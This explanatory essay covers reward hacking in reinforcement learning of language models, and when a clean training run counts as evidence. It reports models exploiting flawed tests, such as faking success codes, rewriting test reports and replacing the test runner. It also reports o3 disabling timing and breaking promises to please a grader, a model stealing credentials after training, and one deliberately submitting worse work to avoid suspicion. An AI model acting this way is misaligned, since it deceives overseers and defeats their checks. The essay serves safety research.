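Real runs don't follow this timetable. Most updates include no sample of a rare exploit, and a neural network shares its parameters among all its answers, so rewarding one answer changes the probability of others. Common methods also rescale the advantage. GRPO, a policy-gradient method that samples a group of answers to each prompt, divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as Bagirov and colleagues explain. If one answer in sixteen gets a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, its advantage becomes nearly 4 instead of 0.94. Each sampled exploit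 then has a larger effect on the update, but the chance that a group of sixteen contains a rare exploit is still only about 16p.

The advantage also depends on how often honest answers pass the tests. An exploit that always passes has an advantage of about 0.05 if honest answers pass 95% of the time, and about 0.95 if they pass 5% of the time. In the second case, the exploit spreads 19 times as fast from the same starting point. Hard tasks should therefore produce more exploitation than easy ones, even when the tests have the same flaw.

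### What makes an exploit likely enough to find

Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) studied exploits in the company's own coding environments. The researchers told the model about the exploits, either by describing them in the prompt or by first training it on synthetic documents, such as invented articles and blog posts, that discussed them. The model learned to exploit the tests and then misbehaved in unrelated evaluations, for example by sabotaging safety research. Yudelson and Ivanov write in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that Anthropic reportedly had great difficulty getting Claude to find exploits without such documents or prompts.

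*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, an open replication by Golechha, Black and Bloom, shows what each source of knowledge contributed. The replication used four open models, two from the Olmo family and two from GPT-OSS, and left three exploits available in a set of programming problems. A program could exit with a success code before the tests ran, return an object that counts as equal to everything, or alter the test report to read "passed".

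When the prompt described the exploits, all four models learned to use them in most training settings, even though the prompt also told them not to. In a separate comparison of prompts, one Olmo model learned fastest when the prompt encouraged exploitation.

The documents had a weaker effect. After training on about 70,000 of them, the models mentioned the specific exploits in 25–30% of answers to general questions about reward hacking, compared with 0–7% for the original models. Without a description in the prompt, the original models never used the exploits in coding tasks, while the document-trained models did so very occasionally. Reinforcement learning then made exploitation common in both Olmo models but in neither GPT-OSS model, and only with larger groups of samples and a looser limit on how far one update could raise an answer's probability. When the researchers accidentally combined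 documents with prompts, all four models learned to use the exploits.

Golechha and colleagues also got more consistent exploitation after switching to harder problems, of which Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve only about 5%. The advantage term predicts this, but they also changed other things.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) made the tests incorrect, so an honest solution would normally fail. With hints in the prompt, some runs of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model learned to exploit the tests and others never did. When the researchers first trained the model on 56,000 documents that described the exploits and presented reward hacking as acceptable, nearly every run was exploiting the tests within 10 to 15 updates. The experiment can't separate the effect of knowing about the exploits from the effect of being encouraged to use them. Runs that learned to exploit the tests eventually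 did so nearly 100% of the time. At that point every answer in a group earns the same reward, so all the advantages are zero and learning stops.

Fine-tuning on examples of exploits can also make a model more likely to sample exploits, including ones not in the examples. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes fine-tuning models on 371 examples of 13 exploit types and testing them on 13 other types. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new ones. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used about 25%, but Qwen used fewer than 5%. Two models with similar skill at finding exploits can therefore differ greatly in how often they sample one during ordinary training.

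#### Partial rewards and easier exploits

As in blind search, partial rewards help when an exploit has several parts. Suppose it has three parts, each with a probability of 1%, so that all three occur once in a million tries. If only the complete exploit earns reward, the calculation above gives about a million updates. If the proxy rewards each part in turn, with the same advantage and step size, each part takes about 220 updates to go from 1% to 99%, or about 650 in all.

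Partial rewards also help reinforcement learning find honest solutions. Bagirov and colleagues' coding model improved when it was rewarded for each test it passed, but its success rate fell from 21.1% to 9.2% when it was rewarded only for passing all of them. The lack of partial rewards would explain why the model didn't improve, but not why it got worse, so that run probably had another problem too.

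Easier exploits can lead to harder ones without any reward for intermediate steps. Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS 120B and another open model, Kimi K2.5, on varied coding environments without giving them documents describing exploits. Both models found their first exploits fairly easily. The researchers used a curriculum, changing the mix of environments as the models mastered some of them. They designed one environment so that no single trick would work everywhere, but GPT-OSS learned to replace the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success.

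The trained models also attempted exploits more often in new environments, but the transfer was inconsistent. They had learned many specific exploits but apparently had not learned to search for new ones. They often tried the first idea that came up and then stopped. In a maze task, they could have manipulated a file that computed the reward, but they usually didn't look for it. On the few occasions when they found it, they exploited it.

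Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) found more dangerous transfer in a larger experiment, reported in *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*. They trained a model the size of Anthropic's Claude Opus on 80 production environments that they knew to be exploitable. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the trained model stole credentials and attacked outside infrastructure to get an answer key. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorized attack in those tests.

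### When the policy finds the shortcut first

Knowledge of a task can also lead a policy to the shortcut before it tries anything else. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) studied this in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* using gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. They presented the boards as text and used GRPO to train four Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Training used an observed reward, while a hidden reward measured what the designers wanted.

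In a task called Absent Supervisor, a short route to the goal crosses a forbidden square, but the observed reward includes the penalty for crossing it only when a supervisor is present. In Boat Race, the agent is supposed to complete laps and earns points for crossing arrows in the right direction, but it can also earn points by stepping back and forth over one arrow. Before training, all four models scored near the bottom on both tasks, with no such gap between the rewards. The table shows approximate results for the two larger models after training.

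| Task and model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor, 7 billion parameters (two of three runs) | 25 | 10 |
| Absent Supervisor, 14 billion parameters | 40 | 25 |
| Boat Race, both sizes | 22 | 0 |

Çağatan and Zhao then tried a prompt that told the model to consider unexplored regions and to question whether the obvious move was best. In Absent Supervisor, the model explored more at first, but it settled on the same unsafe route as before once it found the shortcut. Showing the model ten past steps instead of two didn't help, nor did assigning credit to individual steps. A small bonus for randomness made no difference on these tasks, and one ten times larger made the model's output incoherent.

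Çağatan and Zhao call this a failure of exploration, because the models never sampled the safe behaviour, so training could not reinforce it. That can only be part of the explanation, because the shortcut earns more observed reward than the safe route when the supervisor is absent, and a policy that had tried both would still learn to take the shortcut. In Boat Race, a much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without any training on the task and earned an observed reward of 24, hardly more than the 22 that the trained models earned from one arrow. Even if the trained models had sampled more laps, training would have favoured them only weakly.

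Island Navigation is a better example of failed exploration, because its observed reward is also the true one. The smaller models learned to walk into the water, which ended the episode early and avoided further per-step penalties. Reaching the goal would have given far more reward. In one of the 14-billion-parameter runs the model discovered this, but the result did not hold across runs. More exploration can fix a problem like this, where the proxy already gives the intended behaviour more reward, but it may just find the exploit sooner when the proxy rewards the exploit more.

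### Two DeepSeek models

Comparing related models might show how much exploitation reinforcement learning adds. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks such as cleaning data and searching logs, where both honest solutions and shortcuts were available. DeepSeek-V3 used an exploit in 0.6% of cases (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%), and DeepSeek-R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). In one case, R1-Zero had to train a model and report its accuracy. It read the checking program, found that the program never loaded the model, and submitted invented figures with an empty model file.

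R1-Zero and V3 share an architecture and pretraining, but V3's later training relied mainly on example answers, while R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's rate before reinforcement learning may therefore have differed from V3's 0.6%, because the example answers may have suppressed exploits that the pretrained network would have used. Checking this would require measuring the pretrained network's own rate. Thaman calls the comparison observational for this reason. At three other companies, models trained more heavily by reinforcement learning also had higher rates, but those models differ in other ways too.

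The paper's exploit rates by task type are less reliable than its overall figures. It reports rates between 0.4% and 0.8% for V3, but ten instances with six steps each would give 60 observations per type, so a single exploit would be 1.7%.

### Sharpening the base policy or going beyond it

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that current reinforcement learning methods only make the base policy more likely to produce solutions it could already reach, at least when an automatic checker supplies the reward. They measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

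Whether a trained model outperforms its base model can depend on k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 5% of attempts and another in 1%, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. The average success rate in a single attempt rises from 3% to 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, however, the average chance of solving a problem at least once falls from 96% to 50%.

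Yue and colleagues found this pattern across several families of models and in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose to the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points with 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. For 25 school problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time, the researchers read the reasoning behind its correct answers and found at least one sound solution to 24. Bagirov and colleagues' model, given 128 attempts, also did worse after training than before.

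*ProRL* (2025), a study from Nvidia, reached the opposite conclusion. After much longer training on a wider range of tasks, its model solved some problems on which the base model had failed on every attempt.

The two results are compatible, because training that only sharpens over a short run may do more over a long one. Whether a behaviour is "new" is also a matter of degree, because a language model gives almost any string of text some probability. Yue and colleagues accept that even random text would eventually contain a correct solution. The practical question is whether training can reach behaviour too rare for anyone to find by sampling the base policy. The three-step exploit suggests how it could, since each step becomes common before the next one has to appear.

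If training only sharpens the starting policy, that policy already produces every exploit that the run will learn. A developer could look for them before training, but finding the rare ones would take a very large sample. An audit of 10,000 answers has a 1% chance of revealing a one-in-a-million exploit, while a run with 1,000 updates of 10,000 answers each would draw it about ten times on average. Sharpening can still cause serious harm by making that exploit the policy's usual behaviour.

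If training can produce exploits that the starting policy lacks, the developer has to repeat the audit as the policy changes. The more recent experiments on exploits are inconclusive evidence that it can. GPT-OSS came to replace the test program, and Qi and colleagues' model came to attack outside systems, but either behaviour might have been present at the start at a very low rate. Checking this would require sampling the starting model about as many times as the training run did.

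Yue and colleagues find that a model can gain new reasoning patterns by training on a stronger model's answers. A model can probably learn exploits the same way. In EleutherAI's experiment, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B showed some ability to use one type of exploit only after fine-tuning on examples of other types.

### Why a clean run is weak evidence

If a training run produces no exploits, the proxy may be sound, or the policy may never have sampled an output that exploits the proxy's flaws. EleutherAI built 26 kinds of exploitable test into about 750 coding problems, so its proxies were known to be flawed. Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters still learned to exploit the tests very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In the illustrated run, the measure of exploitation rose about five times more slowly than the reward, and many of the apparent exploits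 were genuine attempts at a solution that were faulty but passed weak tests.

Golechha and colleagues' GPT-OSS models provide an even closer comparison. They didn't learn to use the three exploits with documents alone, but they did when hints were added to the prompt. The flaws in the tests were the same in both cases.

If none of N independent answers contains an exploit, we can be 95% confident that its probability p is below about 3/N, or 3 in 10 million for 10 million answers. This limit applies only to the policy and set of prompts tested, and it doesn't limit how highly the proxy would score the exploit if another policy used it.

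Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a proxy has a serious exploit. If it has one, the developer considers every power of ten between 10⁻² and 10⁻¹² equally plausible for the exploit's probability under the policy. A run of 10 million answers would then draw the exploit about half the time if it exists. If the developer finds no exploit in the run, the chance that one exists falls only to about a third, assuming the developer would recognize an exploit on seeing it.

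Conditions can also change after the run. In Thaman's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 used no exploits on the standard tasks. On harder versions with the same shortcuts available, they used exploits in 1.8% and 1.2% of cases, respectively. Each increase is too small to be conclusive on its own, but the rate rose for all 13 models. A policy's choices also affect what it explores, and therefore which exploits training can reinforce.

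A developer can learn more by deliberately raising p, for example by asking the model to attack the tests, giving it hints, or fine-tuning it on known exploits. If the model finds a flaw, the developer can fix the test instead of relying on the policy not to find it. Thaman made the tasks harder to exploit by restricting file access, protecting the grading code and checking each step. Across all 13 models, the exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate hardly changed.

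## Training selects parameters, and the trained policy may also optimize

An audit of a training run covers only what the policy did during that run. It can't cover exploits that the finished policy works out later, while it is acting. Whether a policy can do that depends on what training has produced, and Goodhart arguments often run together two claims about this:

- The *training claim* is that training favours parameters whose behaviour scores well on the proxy.
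- The *runtime claim* is that the resulting policy itself searches for actions that will score well on the proxy.

In symbols, training looks for parameters

$$\hat\theta \approx \arg\max_\theta\, E[U(\pi_\theta)],$$

while a policy that fits the runtime claim picks, in each situation s, the action

$$a = \arg\max_a\, \hat U(s,a),$$

where Û is the policy's own estimate of the proxy score. Neither formula implies the other. A table that lists the best action for every training situation satisfies the first without comparing any actions when it runs. A chess program that somebody wrote by hand can satisfy the second with no training at all.

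A policy could earn the maximum reward in training without having reward as its goal. But as Maier and colleagues point out, even the standard textbook on reinforcement learning describes training as producing agents whose goal is to maximize reward.

### From a proxy to a catastrophe

Written out in full, the argument that training on a proxy leads to catastrophe has six steps:

1. The developer trains on a proxy that departs from the goal in some situations.
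2. Training favours parameters that score well on the proxy.
3. The finished policy chooses actions by predicting their results and comparing them.
4. It compares them by the proxy score, or by something very close to it.
5. After release, some harmful action would score much higher on the proxy than any useful one.
6. The policy finds that action and carries it out before anyone can stop it.

Step 2 is the training claim, and steps 3 and 4 together are the runtime claim. Going straight from step 2 to step 5 omits the runtime claim. If step 3 is false, the policy follows learned habits, which can still do damage but won't lead it to a harmful action unlike anything in training. If step 3 is true and step 4 is false, the policy searches for something other than the proxy. That might be just as dangerous, but we could no longer use the proxy's flaws to predict what the policy will do.

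Maier and colleagues argue from flawed objectives and imperfect training to an irreversible loss of control. They expect agentic systems to protect their own functioning and resist correction because both lead to higher scores. Training can reinforce such behaviour directly only where it raised the score in training. They also expect systems to resist correction preemptively. A system that does so in ways it has never practised has to foresee the correction and plan around it, so this part of the argument depends on the claim that the trained policy itself optimizes at runtime.

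### When training would produce a searcher

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), the paper Demski was answering in *Selection vs Control*, introduced the usual vocabulary for this problem. It calls a trained network that runs its own search a *mesa-optimizer*, from the Greek for "below". A plainer name is inner optimizer. Its objective is whatever its search uses to compare options, and nobody writes it down. Suppose an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to look for doors or to look for red things, since both earn the same reward in training. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, an agent that looks for red things will go efficiently to the furniture instead of the doors.

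Why would training produce a searcher at all? Hubinger and colleagues treat it as a question of where the work is cheapest. Suppose there are N kinds of task, each needing completely different behaviour, and training can supply P bits of optimization in total. Building a policy that adds x bits of its own on every task costs f(x), and training spreads the remainder over the N kinds. Each task then gets

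$$\frac{P-f(x)}{N} + x.$$

Search adds x − f(x)/N compared with training only habits. This is a net gain whenever f(x) is less than Nx, because training uses f(x) once and the policy gains x on every kind of task. The table uses P = 10,000 and f(x) = x² as an illustration.

| Kinds of task | Bits per task, habits only | Best amount of runtime search | Bits per task with search |
|---|---|---|---|
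| 10 | 1,000 | 5 | 1,002.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 125 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 100 |

Training a policy to search is hardly worthwhile when there are only ten kinds of task, but when there are a thousand, the best use of training is to produce a policy that can search and let that search work out how to do each task.

The calculation adds the two kinds of bits as if they always pushed in the same direction. When the doors are blue, the bits an agent uses to find red things don't help the developer. So the model gives a reason to expect search in varied environments, but it doesn't show what the policy will search for. Hubinger and colleagues themselves point out that training might never reach a search algorithm, because gradient descent moves by small improvements and half a search algorithm may be useless.

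They also expected search to be more likely when a network can store and reuse intermediate results. In 2019 they thought networks relied mostly on habits, because developers used far more computing to train a network than to run it. Today's reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer and can refer back to them, which makes search at runtime easier than it was for most networks in 2019.

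Demski's objection that defining optimizers by internal search leaves out powerful controllers also applies to step 3. A policy that keeps editing code until the tests pass will end up satisfying a faulty test, even if it never compares plans. But such a controller depends on feedback as it goes, so it would have trouble with an exploit that takes ten steps and shows no sign of progress until the last.

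#### Direct and amortized optimization

In 2022 the AI researcher Beren Millidge drew a related distinction between *direct* and *amortized* optimizers. A direct optimizer solves each problem when it arises. An amortized optimizer has learned a function from problems to answers by fitting many solved examples, and at runtime it just applies that function. Millidge regards most deep learning, including language models, as amortized.

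Direct and amortized optimization can fail in different ways, for example when finding square roots. Flint's program, which finds a root by gradient descent on a squared error, is direct. An amortized version might be the straight line through the known roots of 1 and 4. The line gives 1.33 for the root of 2, which is close to the true 1.41, but it gives 34 for the root of 100, which is far from its examples. The direct program can find the correct answer, 10, if someone changes the number in its equation and chooses a suitable step size. But if someone types the wrong equation, the program will solve that equation just as accurately.

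Many systems combine the two. The best game-playing programs that Hubinger and colleagues discuss use a hand-written tree search, guided by a network that has learned which moves look promising.

### Whether reward becomes the target

Even if a trained policy does search, Step 4 still requires it to search for reward or something close to it. In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued that there is no good reason to expect this, because reward "is not the optimization target". In the policy-gradient update, the reward sets the size and direction of the change to the parameters, and the policy needn't receive it as an input. The update strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action. An agent that learns to leave a maze has to represent exits and walls to decide when to turn right, but it has no similar need to represent the reward, which is a number stored on the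 trainer's computer.

Turner also rejected the general inference from "selected for X" to "aims at X". Evolution selected animals for leaving descendants, but animals don't base every decision on how many descendants they will leave.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human preferences, agreed that trained policies probably aren't pure optimizers of anything. But he thought that in a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world, choosing actions because they should lead to reward will tend to outperform trying to do the task. When the reward is imperfect, these two approaches lead to different actions, and gradient descent favours whichever earns more reward. On whether training could reinforce thoughts about reward in a policy that has never had any, Christiano drew a comparison with GPT-3, which came to use the meanings of words although it began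 training with no notion of meaning. He was also less persuaded by the example of evolution, since people do have a fairly strong desire for healthy grandchildren.

Turner answered with a thought experiment about an agent that training has taught to collect raspberries, worth 1 point each. The agent comes to a maze with a blueberry worth 100. It understands that if it ate the blueberry, training would turn it into a blueberry-seeker that collects fewer raspberries. So it stays away, and training never gets the sample it would need to make that change. Another participant found this combination of abilities bizarre, because an agent that can predict the update can also predict the 100 points, and a planning agent would go and get them. Someone else replied that planning agents judge their plans by a learned estimate of value, which might still favour raspberries. This reply returns the argument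 to step 4.

Much of the disagreement depends on how often doing the task and seeking reward lead to different actions. When the actions are the same, they earn the same reward, so the reward favours neither. Suppose the tests are wrong on one task in a hundred, and on those tasks a reward-seeker scores 1 and an honest policy scores 0. The reward-seeker's advantage then averages 0.01 per task. This pressure supports Christiano's view, but it is small, and other influences on training could outweigh it.

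### Several motivations that fit the same training

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Mallen and Shlegeris treat both sides' arguments as instances of one principle. They model a policy as a mixture of *cognitive patterns*, which are computations that affect the policy's actions in some contexts. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it produces leads training to strengthen it. One measure they suggest for a pattern's influence is the KL divergence between the policy's action probabilities with the pattern and with it removed.

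They then ask which motivations would gain the most influence in a coding agent that earns reward from tests and a reward model. Three kinds come out equally well in the simplest version of their model:

- *Fitness-seekers* aim at reward, or at something else close to the cause of being selected, such as keeping their influence after release.
- *Schemers* have some long-term goal and score well because being selected will help them pursue it.
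- *Kludges* are collections of narrower drives and habits that together produce high-scoring behaviour.

The motivation that the developer intended earns slightly less reward than these whenever the reward is flawed. Training might still produce it, because training doesn't push behaviour all the way to the optimum and pretraining may make some motivations easier to learn.

A developer who sees only ordinary training tasks can't tell these policies apart. Mallen and Shlegeris describe an "honest test", in which the developer credibly offers high reward for something harmful or unproductive.

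| What the policy pursues | Ordinary training task | Honest test |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | High score | Takes the reward |
| Influence after release | High score | Declines, to avoid removal |
| A long-term goal of its own | High score | Probably declines, for the same reason |
| A kludge of habits | High score | Depends on the habits |
| What the developer intended | Slightly lower score if the reward is flawed | Declines |

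Declining the reward is therefore weak evidence of good intentions. Developers who discard every model that fails such tests may end up with one that has the intended motivation, or with one that has learned to pass without it.

Arguments about which high-scoring motivations to expect point in different directions. Kludges are quick to run, and they may be all a policy needs if the developer uses only a handful of reward functions. But they do badly in new situations, where a general aim still works. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) adds that reward-seeking is plausible because it is a simple goal that needs no further reasoning about why reward is useful. The same is true of several similar goals, so seeking reward itself is only one possibility. Counting possible goals favours schemers, since a great many long-term goals would lead a policy to behave well in training. None of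 these considerations is quantified, and it is hard to see how anyone would weigh them against each other without experiments.

The model also doesn't account for the order of events in training, which can matter more than the final scores. For example, a policy that learns early on to avoid an exploit because a monitor caught it may never try a subtler version that would have earned reward. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a 2026 follow-up, calls reflection the most important omission. A policy that thinks about its own aims might revise them in ways that reward did not select for.

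In *On Goal-Models*, Ngo questions whether an agent's goal has to be a score, and suggests that a goal is more like a model of how the world should be. For example, an architect has a detailed idea of a cathedral and keeps moving the building closer to it, but may be unable to rate every possible cathedral or choose between gambles on them. Ngo calls utility functions "global but shallow" and goal-models "local but deep". He admits the idea is still rough.

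If he is right, step 4 needs rewording. An agent that steers towards a picture has less reason to go to extremes than one that maximizes a score, because it can reach the state pictured. It can still steer towards the wrong picture, like the thermostat with a biased sensor. A commenter pointed to a working example in which a network that predicts how games unfold is given the condition that the player eventually wins, and then predicts the player's next move. The network plays decently without an internal reward function, though it doesn't reliably choose the move most likely to win.

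### Evidence that networks learn to plan

Hubinger and colleagues gave no examples of unplanned search because they thought it would appear mainly in more advanced systems. Researchers have since found something like it in small systems.

Erik Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, with the program's tree search switched off, so that the network had to pick a move in a single pass. They found that the network represents moves it might play later, and that disturbing those representations worsens its choice of the current move. In positions with one clearly best line, a simple probe could predict the player's following move from the network's activations with 92% accuracy. The network had learned largely by imitating the results of tree search, which is amortized optimization by Millidge's definition, but part of what it learned was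 to look ahead.

Thomas Bush and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The agent had no built-in planner and learned by ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers could read from its activations which way it planned to push each box, and when they edited those plans, the agent followed the edited version. It formed plans by extending paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) worked out more of the mechanism in a network of the same design, including signals that act like value estimates and determine which branch of a plan the network keeps.

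The Sokoban agents come close to meeting Hubinger's definition, so step 3 can happen without anyone intending it. They aren't evidence for step 4, because the reward in Sokoban matches the intended task. An agent that plans to put boxes on targets makes the same moves as one that plans to earn reward.

Language models also plan in some tasks. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that when Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming verse, it activates candidate rhyme words before it begins the line. When they suppressed the chosen word, the model wrote a different line that ended in a different rhyme.

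### Models that pursue scores knowingly

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) largely rules out the possibility that o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, cheated without realizing it. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The model wrote code that found the answer the scorer had already computed, returned it, and disabled the part of the timing that would have shown how long the work took.

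After o3 produced this plan, METR asked it whether the plan matched the user's intent. It answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, it reliably judged its exploits acceptable. Instructions not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried them. When the prompt said the work would help scientists and have real consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 attempts.

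METR found cheating in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another, where the model could read the whole scoring function. A policy that looks for ways to score would produce roughly this pattern. But the second set was also harder, and seeing the scoring function may just have triggered exploits the model had already learned.

METR notes that the models it tested received no reward for their scores in these tests. So o3's behavior there is evidence of what it learned in training, which could be a habit of attacking scorers, a general aim of scoring well, or both. Knowing that an action is unintended doesn't establish which.

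#### Reasoning about the grader

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) examined part of the reinforcement learning that produced o3, before any safety training. As training went on, the model reasoned more often about how it might be scored or monitored, in tests of both ability and alignment. In one environment this reasoning became steadily more common while the total length of the model's reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain that increase. The model also began to search its files for a grader.

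Successful exploits remained very rare throughout that stretch of training, so thinking about the grader can't have spread mainly because it led to cheating that earned reward. It may have spread because working out what a task's tests check also helps with honest work, which fits Christiano's expectation better than Turner's.

Later training doesn't necessarily remove such reasoning. In a test with an impossible coding task, the share of runs containing it fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% between the late checkpoint and the released o3. In a test about falsifying records, the share fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had stopped writing the reasoning down.

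#### Changing what the model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a policy's beliefs about its grader cause its behaviour. If a policy pursues its grader's approval, changing those beliefs should change what it does. They trained copies of the same model on thousands of invented memos, articles and guides. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. For the other copy, they swapped the two preferences. The documents never described how AI models behave, so they gave the copies no behaviour to imitate.

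Each copy then had a task that it could complete only with a certain editing tool, and it had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

| Checkpoint of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often after the first set of documents as it had before seeing any. The second set almost stopped it from breaking promises, even though those documents also described leaders who preferred a finished task to an honest failure.

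The same method showed a similar trend on harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 tests, the late checkpoint followed the grader more than the early one did, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. When the documents set two of those three against each other instead, the preference changed much less between checkpoints. The trend was clear in the short programming tasks and the promise test, but mixed in two of the other tests.

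Before using the method on o3, Højmark and colleagues tested it on models they had trained to please a particular authority. It usually identified the right authority, but a model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader in three of four tests. They attribute this to that model's weak training. If the method itself is biased towards the grader, it could inflate any single result, but that bias would not explain why the preference grew between checkpoints.

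This is the best evidence so far for step 4. The late checkpoint had acquired a general tendency to do what it believed its grader rewards, and new information could redirect that tendency, which would not be true of a fixed habit of breaking promises. The evidence for step 3 is weaker, because a policy could follow a rule like "do what the grader likes" without comparing any actions. In one transcript, though, the model considered honestly reporting failure, wrote "Would grader mark that as a pass?", concluded that it would not, and broke its promise instead. Here the model searched over two options and chose between them by predicted score. The researchers chose the transcript for its clarity, so it shows that such a search can happen but not how often it does.

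They also review similar signs in newer models:

- Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious.
- OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what a task's secret tests contained.
- In Claude Fable 5, researchers located an internal representation of the grader. Steering the model against it during training changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward.

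The Fable result is the hardest to reconcile with a strict reading of Turner's argument, because some of the model's reward depended on representing the grader. It fits his broader view that training builds many context-dependent patterns, and representing the grader could be one of them. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that several sources report both exploits with more steps than before and explicit reasoning about graders.

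### What each level predicts

The training claim and the runtime claim lead to different expectations once a policy leaves the situations it trained on.

| Change after training | A policy of fixed habits | A policy that searches for a high score |
|---|---|---|
| An exploit it learned no longer works | Tries it anyway | Drops it once it expects no gain |
| An exploit appears that training never contained | Misses it, unless it resembles an old one | Uses it if it finds it |
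| The policy learns that the grader now rewards something else | Carries on as before | Changes its behaviour |
| It gets more time to think | Gains little | Examines more options, exploits included |
| The developer fixes one flaw in the tests | Stops benefiting from that flaw | Looks for another |

Current models show both patterns. In one of METR's tasks, agents often wrote code to read the answers to a programming contest from their input, which didn't contain them. METR suspected that training had taught the agents to do this. It looks like a misfired habit, because a policy searching effectively for a high score would have checked whether the answers were there. Yudelson and Ivanov's models, which tried the first exploit that came up and then stopped, also behaved more like policies following a habit. The late o3 checkpoint behaved more like a policy searching for a high score, because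 its conduct changed with its beliefs about the grader.

The difference affects what a developer can conclude from a low rate of exploits in training. If the policy is a set of habits, the low rate is some evidence that it will also rarely use exploits on similar new prompts. But a policy that searches may have a low rate only because no exploit was worth using in training. If a new task gives it access to the file where its score is stored, its exploit rate on that task could be close to 100%.

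A policy that searches at runtime maximizes a second proxy, its own estimate Û of the score, which can be wrong. OpenAI describes models that correctly recognize an alignment test but misjudge which answer it rewards. Such a policy can do harm that even the flawed proxy score would have penalized, so correcting that score won't help unless the policy's estimate also changes.
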